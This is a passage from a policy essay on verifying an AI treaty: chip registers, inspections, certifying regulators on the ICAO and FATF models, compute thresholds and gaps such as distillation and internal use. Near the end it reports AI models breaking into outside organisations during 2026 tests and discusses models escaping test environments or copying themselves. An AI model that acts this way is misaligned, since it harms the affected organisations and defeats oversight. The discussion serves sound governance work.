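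Cameras, seals and remote sensors would have to monitor sites between visits. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. It found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. For AI, it recommends relying mainly on continuous monitoring, including data on power grids and chip exports, with visits to sites where something looks wrong.

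They also want anomalies in the data to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. A chip register would suit this well, since a challenge inspection would follow whenever inspectors found more than an agreed number of chips missing.

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Only a few plants assemble advanced AI chips, and a similar team at each one could record new chips before any state adds them to its accounts.

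Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about recruitment. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it generally limits staff to seven years. Hiring and keeping staff is a serious problem for the evaluation layer but a much smaller one for chip accounting, which needs careful auditors and hardware technicians more than machine learning researchers.

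### When the government would rather not know

If a company secretly sells 400 chips to a smuggler, its national authority and the international agency both want to uncover the sale. The national authority has search powers, local knowledge and access to bank records that foreign inspectors will not have, and other states benefit from its work without contributing to it. MIRI's plan, by Scher and colleagues, depends on this kind of national enforcement. It would have domestic police forces and intelligence agencies work together to find existing chips, using mandatory reports, supply-chain records and whistleblowers.

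If A's government wants the 400 chips for its own secret project, the same authority is the best tool for hiding them. It keeps the register, knows the inspectors' schedule and can explain away discrepancies. Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission dealt with the IAEA while running the early stages of the country's secret weapons programme.

A government may go easy on companies that matter to its economy. When the Department of Commerce set up CAISI in its present form in June 2025, it tasked the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In December 2025, President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The government enforcing limits on chips would then also earn money from their sale.

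The authority could also be too eager to enforce the rules. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and a government with a complete register of chips would know exactly whose computers to shut down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Formal independence helps in countries where a court or a parliament can protect it. Elsewhere, B has to design its checks assuming that A's authority will do what A's leaders want. The international agency should choose which servers to test without telling anyone in advance. INFCIRC/153 already allows some unannounced inspections. B can also watch whether the authority ever brings a case against a company with friends in government.

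The most valuable check is against figures that A doesn't control. If a foreign factory made A's chips, its shipping records show how many should be in the opening stock. For the Huawei chips that China makes at home, the same government has authority over the factory, the buyer and the officials who keep the register.

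## International certification of national AI regulators

State B can count State A's chips and repeat some of its tests, but much of what B knows about A will still come from A's national authority. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes assessing that authority through an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states rather than companies. Other states would restrict trade with any state that failed certification.

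### How certification would work

The IAIO would develop minimum standards with national regulators and industry. Each state would write the standards into its own law and apply them to its companies. The IAIO would then assess whether each state's law meets the standards and whether the state can reliably enforce it. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips, models and other inputs.

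In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a state has to license

- models that take more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP to train, whose developers must describe the project to the regulator in advance;
- companies that train with more than a set amount of computing, which must show good security and a record of obeying the rules;
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips, which must account for the chips they buy, report customers who train frontier models and turn away unlicensed ones.

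The imaginary company in state A would need licences for itself and its model, and the data centre it used would need one too.

This arrangement protects secrets because A's own officials see the company's code, and foreigners examine only the officials' work. A small state without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, and its own courts would impose any penalties.

Sanctions usually hurt the state that imposes them, so each state would rather leave the job to others. To counter this, Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would then lose its own certificate. They concede that this arrangement could break down if a state with a very large market left, because the remaining states might decide that enforcement was too expensive.

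Aviation and the fight against money laundering already have systems like this.

### Aviation: 790 questions and an American rating

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards for civil aviation. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its auditors examine the laws, staff and other resources each government uses to supervise airlines and airports, not the airlines and airports themselves.

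The auditors look for eight "critical elements": aviation law, detailed regulations, a working authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance of licence holders, and the resolution of safety problems. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, they used a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. Each answer is satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and the score is

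effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that builds no aircraft, for example, can leave out the questions about aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to it and it answers 480 satisfactorily, it scores 68.6%, just below the world average of 68.67%.

ICAO can also issue a "significant safety concern" when auditors find that a state may be unable to supervise its airlines or airports properly. This matters more than a slightly low average score because it identifies an urgent problem. States have been less keen to publish the details behind their scores. By mid-2008 all had agreed to disclose something from their audits, but each could choose between the full report and a one-page chart (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

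ICAO can't ground aircraft, but national regulators can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO's standards, and puts those that don't in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under extra inspection, but can't add new ones. The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. The limit applied to every Mexican airline, however safe its own planes were, so the airlines had a strong reason to press their government for better oversight.

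### Money laundering: reviews and lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has 40 recommendations on matters such as customer checks and the ownership of companies. Its reviewers, who are mostly officials from other member countries, rate a country's laws against each recommendation. They separately rate how well the country's system achieves 11 outcomes in practice, such as convicting money launderers. Members discuss and adopt the reviewers' report, and the country gets a list of improvements to make within three years.

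A country with serious weaknesses may go on the "grey list", which means it has promised to carry out an action plan by agreed dates. FATF sends a team to check the results before removing the country from the list. In June, FATF removed Algeria and Namibia after such visits and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina (FATF 2026). The "black list" is for the worst cases and contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

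National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) stresses that American banks' duties come from American law, not from FATF's lists. FATF itself doesn't ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country. The EU, by contrast, normally copies FATF's listings onto its own list of high-risk countries, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. So the reviewers produce a public judgement, and how much it harms the country depends on how governments and banks elsewhere react.

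### What grey-listing and audits have achieved

The best-known estimate of that cost comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). They compared 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other economic differences to control for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP.

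Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used data from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks. After a country was grey-listed, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. They found little evidence of an effect on trade.

FATF doesn't list countries at random, so neither study can fully separate the effects of listing from its causes. A banking scandal, for example, could both frighten investors and bring a country to FATF's attention. Control variables help only if they capture such events. Averages can also hide large differences between countries. Finance.ua's *Монако та ще три країни виключили із «сірого списку» відмивання грошей*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the minister who heads Monaco's government said grey-listing had slowed some transfers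 and investments, but that the overall effect is hard to quantify. Bulgaria spent ten months of 2026 on the grey list, yet its stock index performed best among the world's major indices that year.

These studies measure how much a listing hurts the listed country. Its effect on money laundering is much harder to measure because launderers hide how much they launder. Trager and colleagues cite FATF's finding that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

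Aviation has the advantage of accident records. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though traffic grew enormously. But ICAO began its audit programme only in 1999, and planes, engines and radar had greatly improved by then.

ICAO's own analysis compares actual fatal accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999. Accidents since then have been well below the projection. However, the projection assumes that without the audits, flying would never have become safer than in its best year before them, and ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures. The analysis compares years rather than countries. A stronger test would be whether accidents fell faster in countries whose audit scores rose than in similar countries whose scores didn't.

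The audits may still improve oversight. Among countries that had more than one audit between 2014 and 2024, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. The net gain averaged 4.9 points. Some of that gain could come from countries learning what auditors look for rather than from better oversight.

### Laws that nobody applies

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two common ways that certification fails. An organisation can earn the certificate without changing what it does, or make the required changes without achieving their purpose.

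ICAO's figures suggest the first problem is widespread among governments. The world average is 78.3% for aviation law but only 57.1% for resolving safety problems. In western and central Africa, the two figures are 82.6% and 35.7%. Some of this gap may come from a lack of money rather than insincerity, since a government can copy a foreign law much faster than it can find trained inspectors.

FATF rates outcomes to try to catch countries that adopt laws without enforcing them. Monaco complied with 39 of the 40 recommendations by December 2024, according to Monaco Tribune's *FATF* (2025), but stayed on the grey list until October 2026. During that time it had to show that investigators and courts were using the laws. Its money laundering convictions rose from three in 2021 to 28 in 2025 (Sky News Arabia, *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*). Convictions are better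 evidence of enforcement than statutes, but a country eager to leave the list could also raise its count by prosecuting easy cases.

A government can also reverse a reform after getting credit for it. The United States passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make companies disclose their real owners. AMLP Forum's *FATF publishes follow up report analysing the United States progress* records that FATF then re-rated the country on this subject because of its progress. The US Treasury later exempted companies formed in the United States, so the law covered far fewer companies. FATF criticised the change in its next full review, in December 2026.

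### Political decisions about who fails

That review is a useful test of how FATF treats a powerful member. The United States scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and met or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). Lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duties to guard against money laundering. FATF put the country in "enhanced follow-up", which means extra reporting. Enhanced follow-up is separate from the grey list and does not involve telling banks elsewhere to be careful.

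Monaco met more recommendations than the United States but was treated more harshly. This doesn't prove favouritism, because FATF weighs outcomes heavily and the American results were good. Enhanced follow-up is also normal for large economies. Only five G20 countries had avoided it as of June 2024, if Business Today's *FATF adds Monaco, high-profile European haven for super rich* (2024) is right. Still, FATF's members seem very unlikely to tell the world's banks to be wary of the United States, because it issues the dollar.

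Politics affected Russia's case differently. FATF suspended the country's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, rather than after a failed review. Yet Russia is on neither of FATF's lists, according to *FATF* on Вести.ru, the Russian state broadcaster's website. The European Commission put Russia on its own high-risk list in 2025. An AI body should probably keep its technical findings separate from decisions about membership and sanctions, so that governments can disagree about penalties without changing the findings.

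Poor countries have a different complaint. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. An AI body that applied the same demands everywhere would give failing ratings mostly to countries that have no frontier AI to regulate.

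### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before 2018 the FAA was perhaps the most respected aviation regulator in the world. Then two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and killed 346 people. In both crashes, software Boeing had added to the plane repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The FAA had approved the design, but Boeing had done much of the checking. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change. A congressional investigation in 2020 blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight.

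Some delegation is unavoidable, since the company's engineers know the plane best. ICAO's rules allow it and require the state to supervise the people it designates. But an auditor can confirm that a regulator has a procedure for supervising them without noticing that nobody independent understood the risk of a particular system on a particular plane.

The mistake also spread to other countries because regulators there trusted the FAA and had largely accepted its approval instead of examining the whole design themselves. If certified states automatically accepted each other's AI tests, one bad test could likewise let a dangerous model into all their markets.

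AI regulators would face at least as much pressure to delegate, since even METR relied partly on OpenAI's own test scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor should therefore ask which results the regulator checked itself, and then redo one complete decision from the original evidence.

### An audit for AI regulators

The table shows how an AI audit could combine parts of the two systems. The frequencies and sanctions are suggestions.

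| Layer | What assessors examine | Practical test | How often | Sanction for serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Licences, chip register, inspectors' powers | Trace a random sample of chips from the factory to the rack | Yearly, with monthly data | No new AI chips |
| Evaluation | Testers' skills, independence and access to models | Find abilities that assessors have hidden in test models | Yearly | No large training jobs on foreign clouds; other states stop accepting its approvals |
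| Use | Laws, complaints, closed cases, help to other states | Follow a random sample of complaints to their outcome | Every three years | No market access for the services concerned |

The hidden abilities should be harmless, such as translating an invented language after a secret password. Suppose assessors submit five models, each with a hidden ability, and the regulator passes if it finds at least four of the abilities. A regulator that finds 90% of hidden abilities would pass about 92% of the time, and one that finds half would pass about 19% of the time. Five models are therefore too few for a confident verdict in one year, but a weak regulator would be unlikely to pass several years in a row.

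A single average score would be misleading. Suppose the audit has 100 questions, and a state answers all 30 about its laws well, 25 of 30 about staff and equipment, and 12 of 40 about enforcement. It scores 67%, close to the average score in aviation audits, although it fails most of the enforcement questions. Each layer of the treaty should have its own minimum score, with separate minimums for law and practice within it. ICAO already calculates separate scores for implementation and for the questions that matter most to safety.

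Yearly audits would be much more frequent than those of ICAO or FATF. ICAO carried out about 40 audits in the three years to 2024, a pace that would reach each country roughly every 14 years, though it also collects information between audits. FATF visited the United States in March 2026, according to the Turkish news report *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*, and the findings came out in December. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the computing needed for a given ability would have fallen by more than half in those nine months.

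Countries can also take years to put international standards into practice. FATF extended its rules to cryptocurrencies in 2019. In April 2026, only 51 of 149 jurisdictions largely complied with them, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026).

An AI body could audit regulators every year in the countries that host frontier training, because there are few of them. Other countries could have a lighter review every few years, or let the IAIO monitor any large data centres they host. This would also spare poor countries a trade penalty for lacking a regulator they don't need.

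Most failures should lead to an agreed plan with deadlines, like FATF's. A state that had allowed an undeclared training run would need a faster procedure, closer to ICAO's procedure for safety concerns. The FATF route can be slow. Financial Institutions News (2024) reported FATF's doubts about the effectiveness of Kuwait's measures in mid-2024, and FATF put the country on the grey list in February 2026.

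### Chips, cloud access or markets

Refusing to sell chips is the most natural response to a failure in the compute layer, but it affects only future purchases. A state that already has 100,000 H100s could still perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The threat of a refusal is most useful against a country that is still building its data centres and would lose years of planned growth.

Cloud companies can cut off a customer within hours and restore access just as quickly, so suspending cloud access is a good sanction for a failure that the state can soon correct. The sanction depends on the companies knowing who their customers are, and it has no effect on a state with enough computers of its own.

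Restricting market access has the widest reach, but the goods it covers are the hardest to identify. Trager and colleagues would ban goods if any AI in their supply chain came from an uncertified state. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether AI from an uncertified state helped to design it. Importers could keep records, but these would be easy to falsify. Banning the AI services themselves would be much easier, at least when a known company sells them openly.

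A ban on uncertified models alone should also be easier to defend under world trade law than a ban on every product made with their help. Governments may restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security. When a government relies on the exception for life and health, trade judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. The wider ban would restrict more trade, and judges could more easily find that a milder measure was available. Trager and colleagues expect well-designed AI restrictions to pass this test, partly because they would follow an international standard.

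### Could it bind the United States or China?

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and own the largest cloud computing services. If the United States failed its audit, it would not cut off its own supply. Taiwan makes the chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, so those governments could in theory apply pressure. But Taiwan depends on American weapons and the Netherlands on American military protection, so neither is likely to start a trade war with Washington over an audit.

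China's position is different because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them would add little pressure. Offering chips in return for certification might be a strong incentive, but Trager and colleagues would make certification a necessary condition for exports, not a sufficient one. China could open its regulator to foreign assessors, pass, and still get no chips. It would probably want a written promise of specific sales in return for certification, which the United States would be reluctant to give.

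Foreign markets offer more leverage over the United States and China. China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did, and approved its return in December 2021, more than a year after the FAA. The United States couldn't make China fly the plane. The EU, India or Japan could similarly refuse American or Chinese AI services until they were satisfied with the regulator overseeing them. Such a ban would also hurt their own businesses, especially if the services had no good replacement.

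Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers have fewer shared interests in AI regulation than in aviation or nuclear non-proliferation. They suggest giving the states most advanced in AI more say in the IAIO, just as the IAEA's board gives more say to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also help them block findings against themselves, unless the rules excluded states from decisions about their own certification.

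A more realistic arrangement for these two might copy the FAA. The IAIO would publish its findings on both regulators, and each country would make its own decision about the other's products, so neither would have to give an international body power over its trade. Smaller states could still cite the findings when they refused a service.

Even a perfect audit score for a national regulator would give rival states only part of the information they want, because the regulator may have no authority over military AI. Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, partly because they expect military agreements to take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exemptions for defence or national security across its sample, and notes that governments often regulate those fields through unpublished rules. A military data centre could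 therefore train a model far above every treaty threshold even if the country's civilian regulator had passed its audit honestly.

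## Gaps between the layers and the rules meant to close them

A layered treaty can miss a dangerous model even when the company in state A is honest, its regulator is competent and no secret military site is involved. The model may have taken too little computing to require declaration, or it may have become more capable after the testers approved it. A model can also do damage while testers are still working on it. Extra rules could close most of these gaps, but they are expensive, and some depend on numbers that nobody knows well.

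### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a threshold has to drop tenfold every

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r

years to keep covering that ability. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP must fall to 10^24 in about 2.1 years. At a sixfold rate, it must do so in about 1.3 years.

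Estimates of r vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain from better algorithms at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data are averaged.

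| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 must become 10^24 | Where a 10^25 threshold must be after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues' assumption | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1 year | 10^23 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^22 |
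| MIRI, upper figure | 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The calculation by Ho and colleagues shows where the uncertainty comes from. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which contains models of different sizes that share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But each family supplied only four models. Llama 2 alone would give a fourfold rate and Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference.

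The estimates also measure different things. The threefold figure comes from a study of the main stage of training between 2012 and 2023, while MIRI's estimate includes post-training and measures how much less compute later models need to match a level that others have already reached. MIRI's measure is the relevant one for a threshold, because the authority wants to know how soon someone else could reproduce a dangerous ability with less compute. However, developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that this may make progress look somewhat faster than it is.

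A treaty that caps compute might also slow the fall in compute needs, because much of that fall may depend on training runs growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations, both of which help more at larger scales, could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. In an example Epoch AI gives from the experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. Better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains a large part of the gains, would also keep helping small models under a cap.

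### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, for example threefold every year. Companies could plan around the schedule, but its rate would almost certainly be wrong. If compute needs fell tenfold a year, the threshold after two years would be eleven times too high. If they fell only 1.6-fold, it would be about three and a half times too low, and testers would spend time on models that didn't need testing.

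Regular reviews could correct the error. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. That is too fast for a legislature, and the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and California's vetoed 2024 bill all gave the task to an executive body instead.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the reviewers would get their evidence from the models that the agreement permits. The technical body could require tests of any model from a declared training run to see what developers can now achieve with 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP. It would also watch for new ways of prompting that make an old model perform much better. If a permitted model proved unexpectedly capable, the body could lower the training thresholds, reduce the number of chips people may keep outside monitored sites, or restrict more research.

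These reviews could easily miss a secret breakthrough. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP must use approved techniques, so the tests would mostly show what known methods can do. Someone with a better, forbidden method would not submit the resulting model. The reviews should still detect gradual progress.

Each cut to the threshold also gives the authority more work. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued while the threshold fell threefold a year, the ratio between the two would grow fifteenfold a year, and the authority would have to examine an ever wider range of projects. A strict cap would stop the largest training runs from growing, but lowering it would still make hidden sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of such sites to be the first control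 to fail.

### Catching a capable model of any size

The AI Act allows exceptions to its compute threshold. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model doesn't belong in the "systemic risk" category, and the European Commission can put a smaller model there if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it.

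Designation doesn't require anyone to predict algorithmic progress, but somebody has to notice the model. If a company trained an unusually capable model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and kept it for its own staff, there would be no customers to complain and no public version to test. Designation therefore mainly helps with models that are already on the market.

It would be harder to use between rivals. An international body would have to designate a Chinese or American model over its government's objections, and in MIRI's draft either government could block the decision. A treaty could instead let any party nominate a model that it can buy access to and submit its own test results as evidence. The developer's national authority would then have to run the full tests within, say, 30 days.

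Drafters could go further and impose duties on any developer whose model shows a listed ability, regardless of size, much as the general purpose criterion covers chemicals that are on no list. This would close the gap in the treaty's text, but a developer learns about the ability only by testing, and a university laboratory can't afford the tests that frontier companies undergo. A duty to report the results also gives developers a reason not to test. A compromise would be to require a short automated test for every general-purpose model above a low threshold, such as 10^23 FLOP, and full tests only for those that score unusually well. The short test would miss some dangerous models, but it would still catch more than a rule that ignored every model below 10^25 FLOP.

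### Models that change after approval

Further training is the easiest change to define because it alters the parameters. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For state A's model in the earlier example, that threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 200 times the specialised training that might move it into a higher risk tier. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training doesn't depend on the size of the original, so it is much stricter for large models.

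A developer can also get better results from a model without changing its parameters, since current reasoning models often do better when they work on a problem for longer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that dangerous results may require so much computing at run time that only large, monitored clusters could supply it. That may be true of the most extreme uses, but 16 H100s, the most that MIRI would allow outside a monitored site, have just enough memory for the imaginary model. Even at a tenth of the speed they reach in training, they could generate about 55 million tokens a day, or several hundred books' worth.

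New tools can matter as much as extra computing. A model that could only write text during testing might later be able to run programs, search the internet or place orders with a laboratory. MIRI's list of approved techniques wouldn't include such a change, because it covers only training methods that alter the parameters.

The usual remedy is to test again after defined changes. A treaty could require a new test when

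- the developer has added more than a set amount of training since the last test;
- the model gains access to a new kind of tool;
- the developer raises the computing allowed per task tenfold;
- six months have passed.

Anthropic used a similar rule in a 2024 version of its safety policy, which it has since replaced. The policy called for a full assessment when a model had improved as much as it would with four times the compute, or after six months of progress in post-training and elicitation. The second condition is useful because testers may learn to get better performance from a model that hasn't changed.

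Added training has to be counted cumulatively across updates. Otherwise, under a limit of 10^23 FLOP, a developer could make ten updates of 2 × 10^22 FLOP each and add twice the limit without a test.

Frequent testing is expensive and could discourage useful repairs. If the company updated its model monthly and a full test took six weeks, the approved version would always be out of date, even when a newer one fixed a security flaw. Small updates should probably need only a quick automated test, followed by a full test if the scores change by more than chance would explain.

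### Copies, smaller imitations and open release

Permission has limited value if an authority can't withdraw it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training also creates many copies, since developers spread the parameters across many chips and save checkpoints. A developer who wanted to keep a secret copy could try to extract it from secure hardware, which would be much easier for them than for an outsider.

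Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. If A's company trained a model that failed its tests and then deleted every copy, A still couldn't prove the deletion to B. Barnett would at least monitor what the developer runs from then on and watch for attempts to move the parameters elsewhere, but someone might have copied them before the monitoring began. This is an argument for checking before and during training, because a failed test at the end leaves a problem that neither state can fully fix.

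Open release, where a developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, makes even monitoring the developer impossible. Users can strip out the safeguards, train the model further and run it on their own chips. If the developer shares the parameters with only a few partners, the authorities may be able to stop them from spreading, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Barnett also considers a future model that could acquire computers and copy itself without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and thinks even these might fail.

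The test for open release should therefore be stricter than the test for an online service and measure what a skilled team can do with the model after retraining it and removing its safeguards. This would keep some useful models from small companies and researchers who can't afford to train their own, and they would suffer much of the harm from a mistaken refusal.

Distillation lets a developer imitate a model without copying its parameters, by training a smaller "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Frontier models may not shrink as well, but at the same ratio, a student of the imaginary model would need 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold of 10^25.

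How much the treaty catches depends on what it counts:

| What counts towards the threshold | Total for the student |
|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also the computing used to generate a trillion tokens from the teacher | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Also the teacher's training, as in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The AI Act takes the middle approach by counting the compute used to generate artificial training data, and it would miss this student. Aguirre's rule catches it, but would also catch a simple customer service model that had learned from the same teacher. A treaty could presume that a student has its teacher's dangerous abilities unless the developer shows otherwise with a test. Proving which model was the teacher is harder, because someone can collect a model's answers through an ordinary customer account, and the resulting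 text carries no reliable mark of its origin.

### Systems built from several smaller models

A company could combine five models, each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so that one plans, one writes programs, one searches for information and the other two check the results. Because none of them reaches 10^25 FLOP, the treaty wouldn't require a test, even if the combination could do things that no single model could.

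Drafters could add up the training compute of all the parts, which here comes to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This total is easy to calculate but doesn't measure how dangerous the combined system is. A thousand copies of one model take no more training than a single copy, yet together they may accomplish much more. Five models that translate different languages raise the total but may pose no extra danger.

Testing the complete system makes more sense. Whoever assembles it and offers it to others should have to test it, because the original developers may not know what a customer has built. The trigger could be a combination of features, such as the ability to act for days without supervision, access to outside systems and a large number of copies working together. Assemblers change their systems even more often than developers change their models, and many are small firms, so this rule would probably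 be the most expensive to enforce. Cloud companies could help by reporting customers who run very large groups of AI agents, but they would need to see more than a customer's name and bill to recognise these groups.

Developers can similarly divide hardware, training one model across many clusters that are each small enough to avoid monitoring. MIRI's draft counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, partly to make this harder. Barnett suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters if necessary, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training creates. A lower limit would bring more private computers under supervision, and he concedes that a competent violator might disguise the traffic.

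### Harm before anyone asks for permission

The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including the one at Hugging Face, happened during tests. A treaty whose first capability check comes just before release would have applied too late. It made no difference to the organisations that were broken into whether the model was a product or an experiment.

The incidents are evidence about test environments as well as models. Better isolation might have prevented them, and a few disclosed cases don't show how often tests go wrong. But the developers involved were among the best funded in the world and had strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment. It seems unwise to assume less experienced laboratories would do better, particularly if a treaty required many more of them to run dangerous tests.

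One earlier check would cover the test environment. For instance, before anyone tested a model's hacking ability, an independent engineer could try to get out of the environment and confirm that staff would notice. Testers would begin with few tools and add more as the results came in. The developer would have to report any escape to the national authority and the owner of any affected system within hours.

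Another would examine the model during training. In the 87-day run described earlier, testers could take a copy after a tenth of the compute, on about day 9, and again after three tenths, on about day 26. Training could continue while they ran their tests. Stopping 20,000 chips would waste nearly $1 million a day at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so the authority should order a pause only after a worrying result. Early tests are also less reliable, because a half-trained model hasn't had the post-training that makes it useful. Testers would have to add a quick version of that post-training or risk underestimating the finished model. MIRI's draft and the conditional treaty both provide for such checks during development.

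Internal use is another gap, because a developer can use a finished model for months without releasing it. Barnett worries especially about models that can automate AI research. Developers have a strong incentive to use these models, and their danger is less obvious than that of a model that helps build weapons. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A treaty could require developers to give notice before a model gets wide access to their own systems, and to get approval before it does research with little supervision.

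Barnett also suggests stationing inspectors permanently at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The inspectors would see internal use directly, but they would also see nearly all of the companies' trade secrets, and they would need legal powers that invited evaluators lack.

### Rules for developers instead of models

Many of these gaps arise because the treaty regulates one model at a time. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The rules would apply to large companies that develop frontier AI, identified by something like their total spending on AI research and development. They would cover each company's security, internal research and use of its own models, whatever the size of any particular training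 run.

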